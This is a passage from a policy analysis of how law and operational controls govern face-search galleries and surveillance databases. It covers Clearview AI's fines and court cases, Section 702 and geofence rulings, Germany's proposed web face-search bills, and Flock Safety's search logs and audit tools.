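| Country | Date | Fine | Order on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Italy |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Delete UK residents' data |
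| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Greece |
| France | October 2022 and May 2023 | €25.2 million | Delete data on people in France (ordered in 2021) |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations |

Clearview doesn't appear to have paid any of its EU fines, which total €95.7 million. Computable (2024), a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the French and Greek fines were unpaid. The second French fine was a penalty for ignoring the first order. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, wrote in October 2025 that Clearview had neither challenged the EU decisions nor complied with them. Clearview also doesn't seem to have deleted data on a large scale.

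The Dutch data protection authority has so far been unable to enforce its decision against Clearview. It backed its four orders with further penalties of up to €5.1 million, and according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the orders effectively require Clearview to stop its current operations in the EU. Clearview didn't file an objection, so it can't appeal. Its chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, as reported in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). According to another article in Computable (2024), the authority can't send a bailiff to the US or shut down Clearview's servers, which are all outside the EU.

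The authority therefore looked into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In Austria, where serious privacy violations can be a crime, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025. If prosecutors take up the case and win, the managers could face prison, and travelling to Europe would become risky for them.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations not to use it. Clearview now has no clients in the UK or the EU, but European law hasn't removed Europeans' faces from its database.

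### Clearview in the British courts

The UK is the only European country where Clearview has contested its fine. The First-tier Tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023, ruling that UK data protection law didn't cover the company's work for foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, won on three of its four grounds, according to its statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

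The GDPR applies to a company with no office in the UK if its processing relates to monitoring how people there behave, so the main question is what counts as monitoring. The tribunal held that collecting and sorting data is enough if the purpose is to let someone, possibly another company, use it later to build a profile of a person. Clearview had argued that it only collects and indexes data, and that monitoring requires some further analysis. Clifford Chance's *ICO v Clearview AI* quotes the tribunal's comparison with a camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors guests even if nobody ever watches the recording.

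Under this interpretation, the operator of any derived index can be monitoring people before anyone runs a search. The interpretation also fits what Clearview stores. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) mentions pictures of people drinking, smoking or watching sport, which together reveal a good deal about someone's life. But the boundary isn't sharp. A foreign archive that saves web pages also collects pictures of British people for later use, and it falls outside the rule presumably because nobody designed it for profiling.

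The tribunal also rejected the argument that working for foreign governments exempts Clearview from the law, because it saw Clearview as a private company selling a service, not a state.

On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment had been reported by early December. Crane (2026) notes in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* that the case concerns the reach of both the EU and the UK versions of the GDPR, though a British ruling wouldn't bind courts in the EU.

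*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states exempts that work. The account relies on Privacy International's written argument because Clearview's was not published with it. Privacy International says Clearview loses if the answer to the first question is yes. Even then, the case would return to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified. Payment is therefore still some way off, more than four years after the fine.

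Burt reports Clearview's claim that a deletion order could end its business, and the way its gallery works helps explain why. To delete UK residents' images, the company has to know which people live in the UK. According to the British findings, only about 2% of its images had location data, so for the rest it would have to guess from the web page or the caption. It could delete every picture that might show a UK resident, but it would then lose many pictures of other people. If it kept scraping, it would also soon collect the same faces again.

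Clearview partly created this problem itself. British Columbia's commissioner had ordered the company to make its "best efforts" to stop collecting residents' faces and to delete those it had. Clearview said it couldn't. But during litigation in Illinois, it had agreed to take steps to stop collecting the faces of Illinois residents and to block its clients from searching those it already had, and it didn't explain why it couldn't do something similar for British Columbia. The court in British Columbia upheld the order. A company can comply with a best-efforts order more easily than with one for complete deletion, but a regulator also has more trouble proving that the company has disobeyed it. Australia's privacy commissioner ordered deletion in 2021 and announced in August 2024 that it would take no further action to enforce the order.

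### A settlement paid in shares

Even in the US, where courts can seize Clearview's assets, people in its face database have received little. Clearview settled a class action covering everyone in the US whose biometric data it holds, but it didn't have the cash to pay, so it offered the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, payable if it went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

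On 13 July 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled approval of the settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* and sent the case back to the lower court (Hamilton, 2026). The court objected to how the parties had divided the money. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but nobody who represented only that last group had agreed to this.

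It saw no fundamental problem with paying people in shares, or with a settlement that put no new limits on what Clearview does. Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model voluntarily, and a trial might have used up its money before it paid anyone. This is a reasonable judgment about compensation, but the deal would have been an odd privacy measure, because the people in the gallery would have earned more if Clearview sold more searches of their faces. Bankrupting the company wouldn't necessarily have protected them either, since creditors might have wanted to sell the gallery, its most valuable asset.

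### The Everalbum order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt more thoroughly with a smaller company, Everalbum, a California business that ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on, but for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum had also combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition software, which it sold to businesses. It had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

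The settlement with Everalbum became final in May 2021. It included no fine but required the company to delete the photographs and videos of users who had closed their accounts, the face embeddings of users who hadn't expressly agreed to them, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The order lists embeddings separately, so the company couldn't delete the pictures and keep the embeddings made from them.

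Deleting the embeddings protected users more than deleting the models did, because a business could replace Everalbum's models by buying or downloading others. The main reason to delete the models was to keep the company from profiting from the pictures it had misused. The EDPB's approach could lead to a different result, since it might let a company keep using a truly anonymous model even after unlawful training.

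The FTC could make the order because it had jurisdiction over Everalbum and because the company had, according to the complaint, misled its users. A company that scrapes strangers' faces has usually made no promises to them, and the US has no general federal law that requires their consent before someone computes a face template.

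## Laws on searching and combining databases

Everalbum had to delete embeddings it should never have made, but many databases are legal to hold. A phone company has to know roughly where its customers' phones are to connect their calls, and a police force needs records of its cases. The law can protect the people in such databases mainly by limiting who can search them, for what reason, and which other records can be searched with them. Some experts would regulate most data this way and worry much less about who collects it.

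### Should the law control collection or use?

The best-known argument for this approach is *Big Data and Privacy*, a May 2014 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and business leaders who advised President Obama. The report recommended that policy focus more on how people use data and less on its collection and analysis. PCAST considered widespread collection unavoidable, because cameras and other sensors pick up far more than their owners need. Software can also combine harmless records and infer something sensitive, so nobody can tell at the time of collection which records will matter. Asking for consent at that point achieves little, since hardly anyone reads privacy notices. PCAST argued that data and programs cause harm only when someone uses them together, for example to refuse a person a loan.

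Craig Mundie, a Microsoft adviser and a member of PCAST, made a similar argument that spring in *Privacy Pragmatism*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. He proposed that personal data travel in an encrypted wrapper that listed the permitted uses. A program would need approval to open the wrapper, and regulators would audit the programs and punish misuse.

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in Slate that September with *The Potemkinism of Privacy Pragmatism*, arguing that rules on use look solid but offer little protection because they are hard to enforce. Outsiders can't see what a company does with data on its own computers. Companies can also challenge limits on use as limits on free speech. They did so successfully in 2011, when the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing.

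Daniel Solove is closer to PCAST's view in his 2024 article, discussed earlier, because he asks lawmakers to focus on use, harm and risk. Yet in *The Great Scrape* (2025), he and Woodrow Hartzog argue that scraping personal data violates nearly all the main principles of privacy law, and that data isn't free to take just because anyone can view it. The two positions are compatible if risk can begin before anyone uses the data.

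### Testing the arguments on a face index

PCAST was right that no law will stop people from taking photographs. But computing 60 billion templates from photographs is a company's decision, and a law can forbid it without forbidding cameras. Debates about collection and use easily miss the step between them, building the index. PCAST treated that step as analysis, which it also wanted policymakers to worry about less.

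Suppose a law lets a company index every face on the web but allows searches only for missing children. The company obeys for five years, and then a thief copies the index. Anyone who searches the copy for another purpose breaks the law, but the police would first have to find them. The index could also be used for another purpose without being stolen. The company might go bankrupt and sell it, or a new government might also allow searches for shoplifters. In either case, the new searches could start immediately because the index would already exist.

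A supporter of use rules could sensibly answer that the company should protect its index properly. But that is a rule about keeping data, so anyone who gives this answer accepts that regulating use is not enough.

Mundie's wrapper would help very little here. A photograph scraped from a web page has no wrapper, and the template made from it is a new file that won't carry the original conditions unless the software copies them. Maya's employer had the same problem with its pay review.

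Hoofnagle's point that rules on use are hard to enforce applies to PimEyes' unchecked rule that searches are for personal use only. But rules on collection can be just as hard to enforce, as Clearview's unpaid fines show. Sweden's fine against its own police suggests that rules on use are valuable when rules on collection fail.

Solove's approach is reasonable for a face index if "risk" includes theft and later misuse. But someone has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong, and the operator has an incentive to underestimate it. The AI Act's ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the operator's estimate.

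A law on galleries of strangers' faces has to specify whether they may exist at all. The argument for regulating how records are used is much stronger when someone has to keep them anyway. In several such cases, courts have begun to treat a search as a separate intrusion, even when the records were collected lawfully.

### Searching intercepted messages

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. These communications are stored in a database, including messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. An FBI agent can then search the database for an American's name or e-mail address, although Section 702 doesn't allow the government to target Americans.

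The leading case is *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), which concerned a Brooklyn resident who was arrested in 2011 and pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. A federal appeals court accepted that the government could lawfully intercept messages like his. But it held that searching the stored messages for a particular person may have to be judged separately under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Similarly, police who lawfully seize a phone normally still need a warrant to search it.

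The appeals court sent the case back, and in December 2024 a trial judge ruled that searches for Americans require a warrant or a recognised exception. The judge still allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, the special court that supervises this surveillance has rejected the argument for a warrant, so the question remains open.

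Rules on searching can fail badly. Lawfare, a national security law site, reports that in 2022 the surveillance court found the FBI had run about 278,000 improper searches for Americans in intercepted messages. Some agents misunderstood the standard, and some searched for many people in one batch. FBI systems also included the messages in searches by default, so agents could search them without meaning to. The number of searches for Americans later fell from roughly 57,000 a year to 5,500. The drop doesn't show how many of the remaining searches were justified, but it suggests that rules on searching can change behaviour when a system logs each search and a court reviews the logs, which doesn't happen with searches by PimEyes' customers.

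Section 702, the law behind the database, was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026, after Congress had postponed its expiry from 20 April to 30 April and then into June. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House had passed a three-year renewal, with criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement, and that the Senate had declined to take it up. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders and the rules attached to them stay in force until the orders expire. After that, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

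Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of 20 November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates, who have long sought a warrant requirement, opposed this without major reforms. A warrant requirement matters even if Congress never renews the law, because ending interception doesn't by itself delete the messages agencies already have.

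### Looking up everyone near a crime

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce records of the phones that were near a given place at a given time. Google kept such records for hundreds of millions of users who had turned on Location History, a feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres.

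The police narrowed the list in stages. Google first gave them the locations, without names, of 19 users whose phones were within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery (Macdonald, 2026, *Supreme Court limits police searches of phone location data*). The police chose some of these users and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-metre circle. Finally, Google named three people, including Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery.

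In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided six to three on 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court held that police carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained Chatrie's records. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The majority replied that even a short record can reveal a great deal, and that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't depend on the amount of data. It considered the case for protection even stronger because police can pick whichever hours they want from a database that covers everyone.

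The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people who give information to a company can lose the right to object when the police obtain it. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. The majority didn't accept that this was a free choice in the ordinary sense, because Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the feature on and often warned that their devices wouldn't work correctly without it.

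After the ruling, a lower court still has to determine whether the warrant was valid. Justice Jackson would have ruled that it wasn't, because no judge supervised the later stages. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Chatrie will probably gain nothing from winning, since courts are likely to accept that the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

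Justice Alito noted in dissent that Google now keeps location data on users' phones instead of its own servers, so the same request to Google would produce nothing. That change protects Google's users better than the ruling does. A warrant isn't a high barrier, as the computer scientist Jason Hong told Macdonald, because judges approve the overwhelming majority of applications. Other apps still collect locations on their own servers, however, and police can sometimes buy the data. The ruling concerned records police had demanded from a company, so its effect on purchases is uncertain.

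It is also unclear whether *Chatrie* will limit face search. Like the search in that case, a search of Clearview's gallery starts without a named suspect, checks everyone in a database and reaches years into the past. But many of the pictures were public, and the police pay for the search as ordinary customers. A defendant could argue that a face template reveals more than the picture it was made from, much as a location history reveals more than a single sighting in the street. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told Macdonald that the decision "plants the seeds" for arguments against other kinds of mass surveillance, such as networks of street cameras.

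### Matching government records

The US has had a law on combining federal databases since 1988. In the 1970s, government agencies began comparing welfare rolls with lists of federal employees to find people drawing benefits they weren't entitled to. Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, which allows such comparisons but requires agencies to follow a set procedure.

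Before the agencies match records, they must sign a written agreement that states the match's purpose and legal basis, the records involved and when they will destroy them. A board inside each agency must approve the agreement, and the public must receive notice. If the match suggests that somebody isn't entitled to a benefit, the agency generally has to verify this independently, tell the person and give them time to respond before it stops the payment. These steps would catch many record linkage errors, such as matching two different people who share a name and birth date.

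However, the act covers only certain purposes, mainly checking whether people qualify for federal benefits, recovering money from them and comparing federal payroll records. The table shows how it applies to four kinds of match.

| Match | Does the 1988 act apply? |
|---|---|
| Veterans' pension claims against Social Security income records | Yes |
| ICE's list of names against addresses held by a benefits agency | Probably not, because the purpose is immigration enforcement |
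| A state's voter roll against federal citizenship records | Probably not, because voting isn't a benefit payment |
| Two databases that belong to one agency | Usually not |

The act therefore applies to finding fraud and overpayments, the stated purpose of President Trump's 2025 order on data sharing, but probably not to the uses that have caused the most alarm. The order requires sharing only as far as the law allows, so it doesn't remove the procedure for benefit checks. But the act exempts matches within one agency, so if officials first move several agencies' records into one agency's system, later comparisons may fall outside the act, even though they reveal the same things.

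Other rules still apply to that first transfer. The act amended the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally bars an agency from disclosing a person's record to another agency without written consent. But there are many exceptions, including one for "routine uses" that the agency has announced in advance and that are compatible with its reason for collecting the record. The Privacy Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes many of the people ICE is looking for.

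Congress wrote the matching rules when comparing agencies' files took planning. A written agreement suits two agencies that exchange files every few months. It is harder to apply to an AI assistant that can search both sets of files whenever an official asks a question, because each question may have a different purpose.

### The German ruling on police data

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police automatically combine and analyse data they already held. Hesse's police were using software from the US company Palantir thousands of times a year.

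The court held that this analysis intrudes on people's rights again, separately from the original collection. One reason is that the police may use the data for a new purpose, such as searching witness statements about a burglary for links to drug dealing. The other is that the software can produce new knowledge. For example, a woman might have reported a stolen bicycle, later witnessed a car crash and once lived in the same building as a suspect. None of these records would interest an investigator on its own, but software that joins them might present her as someone who appears repeatedly in police files and has a link to the suspect.

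The severity of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. Looking up one number plate in one database is a minor intrusion, while letting software search everything for patterns is a severe one. The court allowed severe intrusions only to protect especially important interests, such as someone's life or freedom, and only when there are specific signs of danger. Lawmakers can permit analysis for lesser reasons if they restrict the data and methods enough. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg neither properly limited analysis to the most serious cases nor properly restricted the data and methods. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

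This is almost the reverse of *Chatrie*, where the majority refused to make protection depend on how much data the police obtained. The American rule is easier for an officer to follow, but the German one suits AI better, because searching for one name and automatically searching every file are different kinds of intrusion, even if each takes a single click. The German rule also gives lawmakers a reason to limit what the software can do instead of only requiring a judge's approval.

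### Germany's plan to search the web by face

In late 2023, journalists uploaded the wanted poster of Daniela Klette, a suspected left-wing terrorist who had been in hiding for decades, to PimEyes, a public face-search website. They found her in Facebook pictures of a capoeira group in Berlin. According to Kolain (2025) in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*, the police followed the journalists' lead and arrested her a few weeks later. The police were embarrassed that reporters had found her with a search that officers were not permitted to run.

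After a terrorist attack in Solingen in 2024, the German government proposed letting the police and the migration authorities run such searches. Section 15b of the Asylum Act lets the migration authorities run them to help identify asylum seekers. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, blocked the police powers. According to Kolain, the conservatives objected that the Bundestag, the elected chamber, had weakened the package, so the block wasn't a victory for privacy.

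The conservatives now govern with the Social Democrats, and in late April 2026 their cabinet adopted three bills that revive the plan. A new section 98d of the Code of Criminal Procedure would let investigators automatically compare a suspect's face with pictures on the public internet to identify or locate the person. The bills would also give related powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), the Federal Police and the migration office. Heise's *Digital dragnet search* reports that investigators would need a judge's order and suspicion of a crime of "considerable importance", a standard critics consider too broad. Requiring a judge's order is an improvement on the March draft, which required only a prosecutor's.

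Under a new section 98e, the bills would also allow software to link police databases that are now separate. Heise's *Digital dragnet* suggests that the Justice Ministry wants to get around the Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling. The minister, Stefanie Hubig, has promised that humans will still make the decisions. That wouldn't address the court's main concern, because the software would connect people's records before an investigator decided anything.

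The government says that it won't build a permanent database of images for the web search and that the search may not include live webcams. The ministry describes the search as a faster version of what officers already do when they look through social networks by hand.

AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) had already argued that this kind of search needs a database of everyone's pictures. The group, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, then commissioned an expert opinion from the information scientist Dirk Lewandowski. According to Heise's *Study*, he found that software without a database can compare two pictures but can't practically search for one face among many. It would have to repeat the comparison on a massive scale, so a live search of the web is "only theoretically possible". The Bundestag's research service reached much the same conclusion.

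With a stored index, the police would do the eight-week download estimated earlier only once and then search for each suspect in seconds, instead of repeating the download every time.

A narrower search could work without a lasting index. If the police wanted to check 500 accounts connected to a suspect, with 200 pictures each, they would have 100,000 pictures, or 10 GB at 100 KB each. A computer that embeds 100 pictures a second would finish in about 17 minutes, and the police could then delete everything. The search would also be targeted, so the AI Act's ban might not apply. But this method would probably not have found Klette, because nobody knew which accounts to check.

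The European Commission's guidelines count even a temporary collection as a database. Deleting the index after a search of the whole web therefore doesn't solve the legal problem, and neither does the government's promise that the database won't be permanent.

### Searching a gallery that somebody else keeps

On 21 September 2026, the Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts on the bills. Their views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Koever (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reports that nearly all of them, apart from the police representatives, wanted changes.

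Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, welcomed the bills' technology-neutral wording and said that using an outside service such as PimEyes would spare the authorities from collecting and storing public pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Koever objects that PimEyes violates the same act by collecting the pictures, so the police would be relying on a company's illegal collection.

Link's remark points to a gap between rules on holding a database and rules on searching one. The AI Act's ban covers building a gallery but not searching an existing one. The German bills set conditions for the search, such as a serious crime and a judge's order, but on Link's reading they don't require the gallery to be lawful. A police force could then comply with both sets of rules while using, and paying to maintain, a gallery that nobody in the EU may build.

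Data protection law partly fills the gap, as the Swedish fine shows. But a German statute that expressly permitted biometric web searches would give the German police a legal basis that the Swedish police lacked. Opponents could still argue that the statute violates EU law or the German constitution, but the dispute could take years to settle.

To use an outside service such as PimEyes, officers would have to upload the suspect's face, and the company could then see whom the German police were looking for. The bills require the police to delete data, but that wouldn't remove anyone from PimEyes' gallery. AlgorithmWatch's Pia Sombetzki told the committee that the deletion duties would achieve nothing, because people would have to assume that their faces were in a database anyway.

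Journalists, stalkers and criminals can all use PimEyes while detectives can't, which gives the police a fair complaint but is also an argument for acting against PimEyes. The Record's *German officials advance legislation that would expand law enforcement use of surveillance* reports that the privacy group noyb sued Hamburg's data protection authority the day after the cabinet published its bills. According to noyb, the authority has found PimEyes' conduct illegal but has done nothing because the company is based in Dubai. If the police become customers, the government will have even less reason to press for action.

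Lawmakers could close the gap by allowing the police to search only galleries that their owners built lawfully. This would be easy to write into the bills, but it would limit investigators to targeted searches and the photographs the state already holds. The government would have to admit that current EU law doesn't allow it to search the whole web for a face, and then argue openly for changing that law.

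The bills had their first reading in July, when more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against them (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). No final vote had been reported by early December. Readers of news coverage may confuse the bills with a separate reform of the Federal Police Act, which parliament passed on 25 September (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*). That reform allows live face recognition (taz, 2026, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*), which can compare passers-by with a limited list of wanted people and so doesn't need a gallery of everyone on the web. In an earlier test at a Berlin station, live recognition software wrongly flagged about one person in 200, or 600 a day, according to AlgorithmWatch.

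Section 15b, which lets the migration authorities search the web, is already law. Kolain expects it to be challenged before the Constitutional Court or the EU's Court of Justice, and either court would face the same question about the missing database.

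## Controlling access, logging searches and deleting entries

The operator of an index has to choose who gets an account, what users must enter before they search and when records are deleted, whatever the courts decide about searches. The right choices depend on the threat. A thief may break in and copy the index. A rogue insider, such as one of the operator's engineers, may read it without using the search page. An authorised user may search for a bad purpose, such as a police officer looking up an ex-wife. The operator may also sell the index or lose it in a bankruptcy, or a government may order the operator to hand over data.

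The table gives a rough rating of how much each control helps against these five threats.

| Control | Theft | Rogue insider | Authorised user with a bad purpose | Sale or new owner | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing some kinds of customer | None | None | Some | Little | None |
| Strict login checks | Some | Little | Little | None | None |
| Required reason or case number | None | None | Little | None | None |
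| Logs that somebody reviews | Little | Little | Some | None | Little |
| Approval by a second person | None | None | Some | None | Little |
| Warrant requirement | None | None | Much | None | Some |
| Limits on how much a user can search or export | Some | Little | Some | None | Little |
| Early deletion | Much | Some | Some | Much | Much |

Most of these controls act on the search page, so they do little about a thief, an insider or a new owner, who can go around it. Early deletion helps against all five threats, because nobody can steal, sell or hand over a record that no longer exists. (Encryption, covered earlier, mainly helps against theft.)

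### Who gets an account

The simplest control is to refuse whole groups of customers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric law in 2020, and a judge signed their settlement on 11 May 2022, according to the ACLU's page on the case. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* explains that the settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most businesses and other private customers in the US access to its gallery. The ban covers free and paid access, with narrow exceptions (PetaPixel, 2022). Clearview also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, according to JD Supra, so that restriction should end in 2027.

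A ban like this is fairly easy to enforce, because a court can check a customer list more easily than customers' motives. It keeps a landlord or a jealous husband from buying an account. But it left the gallery intact, and the gallery has roughly tripled in size since. It also does nothing to stop police officers from misusing their authorized accounts.

The best evidence on that problem comes from cameras that track cars. Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, has put up more than 120,000 roadside cameras across the US since 2017. Its software reads each passing car's number plate, notes features such as make and colour, and stores them with the time and place. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reports that the cameras add 20 billion scans a month and that Flock has about 7,000 police agencies as customers. The stored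 records form a derived index of cars, much like a face gallery, and outsiders have obtained millions of entries from its search logs.

Flock made multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof such as a code sent to a phone, mandatory for everyone only in August 2026. Belanger (2025) reports in *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras* that two members of Congress had complained about the company's security practices nine months earlier. The extra step stops a thief who has only a password. It is less useful against users who cooperate with each other, because someone who lends a password can also read out a code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reports that after Flock paused the Border Patrol's own access, federal immigration officers could still get data through local police, who ran searches for them or lent them logins.

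### What the search logs contained

EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025 through public records requests. Officers had to type a reason before each search. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only "protest" as the reason. Police in Tempe, Arizona, searched for any red vehicle on the road during part of the weekend of a large rally. A few searches had an obvious justification, such as the 22 that an officer in Wichita ran to investigate a tip that someone planned to harm protesters.

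Later logs show that police also used the system for more ordinary purposes. Police at a school district in Buford, Georgia, ran over 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, some of them across more than 5,800 camera networks. EFF found that these checks made up more than half of all searches by the district's police. Officers at 26 agencies used the system for noise complaints. These uses did not necessarily break any rules, since many agencies had none against them.

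In *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?*, Flock Safety (2026) replied that 19 of about 3,900 agencies, or 0.48%, had made protest-related searches. That figure covers only the "No Kings" rallies of June and October 2025. With EFF's count for all protests, the share is at least 1.3%. Flock is right that a few hundred searches are a tiny fraction of 12 million. But around 20% of the searches, or about 2.4 million, gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation" or "suspect". Nobody can classify these from the logs, so the true rate of misuse could be close to Flock's figure or far above it.

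A log entry can raise questions about a search that may take the case file to answer, as one disputed search shows. A sheriff's official in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,345 cameras with the note "had an abortion, search for female". Flock cites the sheriff's statement that deputies were worried about a missing woman's safety. However, EFF obtained documents in October 2025 showing that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors about possible charges. Flock's reply, published months later, doesn't mention these documents.

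### Why logs didn't stop stalking

Flock logs every search, but The Washington Post found at least 50 officers who had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing Flock or similar systems to spy on people, and then confirmed more than a dozen further cases. One police chief searched the license plate of his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely of Georgia, hundreds of times. In some towns, the chief is also the administrator who is supposed to review the logs.

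Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that these cases came to light because the logs exist. That is partly true, but a log deters people only if they expect somebody to read it. If a reviewer reads a share s of all searches at random and recognises an improper one with probability q, then for an officer who makes k improper searches:

chance of catching the officer = 1 − (1 − s × q)^k

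A reviewer who reads 1% of searches and always recognises abuse would catch 95% of officers who make 300 improper searches, but only 3% of those who make three. If officers enter "investigation" as the reason for each search, and the reviewer recognises only one in ten of the improper searches they read, those rates fall to 26% and 0.3%.

San Jose police and other California agencies searched the city's database 3,965,519 times in about a year, or roughly 10,500 times a day, so reviewing even 1% of the searches would mean reading about 105 every day. Software can check more of them. In April 2026, Flock introduced an optional tool called Audit Assistance, which looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity at night. According to Kantra (2026), it can also flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers, and a Georgia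 sheriff credited it with exposing three deputies.

The tool is probably good at finding obsessive behaviour, but an officer who makes one search as a favour leaves no such pattern. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that a San Jose officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been. The ACLU (2026) points out that nobody independent has evaluated the tool, and that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether it catches 95% of them or 5%. An agency could test this by planting fake improper searches and counting how many the tool flags.

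Outsiders can learn less from Flock Safety's search logs than they used to. Flock has removed officers' names and number plates from the logs it shares across its network, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, a page by activists who oppose the company. Flock also lets agencies leave search reasons and case numbers out of what they release to the public. Public scrutiny conflicts with confidentiality here, since a search log can reveal whom the police suspect or which victims they are protecting. A reasonable compromise would be to replace each officer's name and each plate number with a code that stays the same throughout the log. Outsiders could then see that one officer had searched for one car 40 times without learning the officer's name or the plate number.

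States differ on whether the public can see the usage logs of license plate readers. According to Chen's *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (2026), Connecticut treats the logs as public records once the agency has blacked out the plate data. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* exempts them from public records requests. It does require an annual public report that includes known cases of misuse, and an internal audit every 30 days, though the audit is a poor check on a chief who conducts it himself.

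### Reasons, second approvers and warrants

In August 2026, about a week after the Post's report, Flock announced that by the end of the year every search would need a case code and every police customer would have to use Audit Assistance. According to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), officers will be able to skip the code in an emergency, but the software will flag the search for review. The software will also lock out users whose activity looks abnormal until an administrator has checked it.

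Earlier versions of the reason requirement were easy to get round. The ACLU reports that a filter meant to block forbidden searches accepted "hehehe" as a reason. Flock then made officers choose an offence from a list (Colwell, *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*), but a dishonest officer can see from the list which answers are acceptable. A case code will work better only if software checks that the case exists and is open, and that the officer is working on it. Flock's announcement doesn't describe such a check. Still, a false case code is useful evidence later, because an officer who enters one has plainly lied, whereas "investigation" is too vague to prove false.

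Approval by a second person is stronger, because an officer with a bad purpose would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. It also takes a lot of staff time. If approving each of EFF's 12 million searches took two minutes, that would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time for a year. Connecticut requires a supervisor's approval for a rarer request, which is to keep plate data for a criminal investigation beyond the normal limit. Second approval would also suit face searches, searches across state lines and searches for a named person. It fails when the approver works for the person asking, so a police chief's searches should go to someone outside the department.

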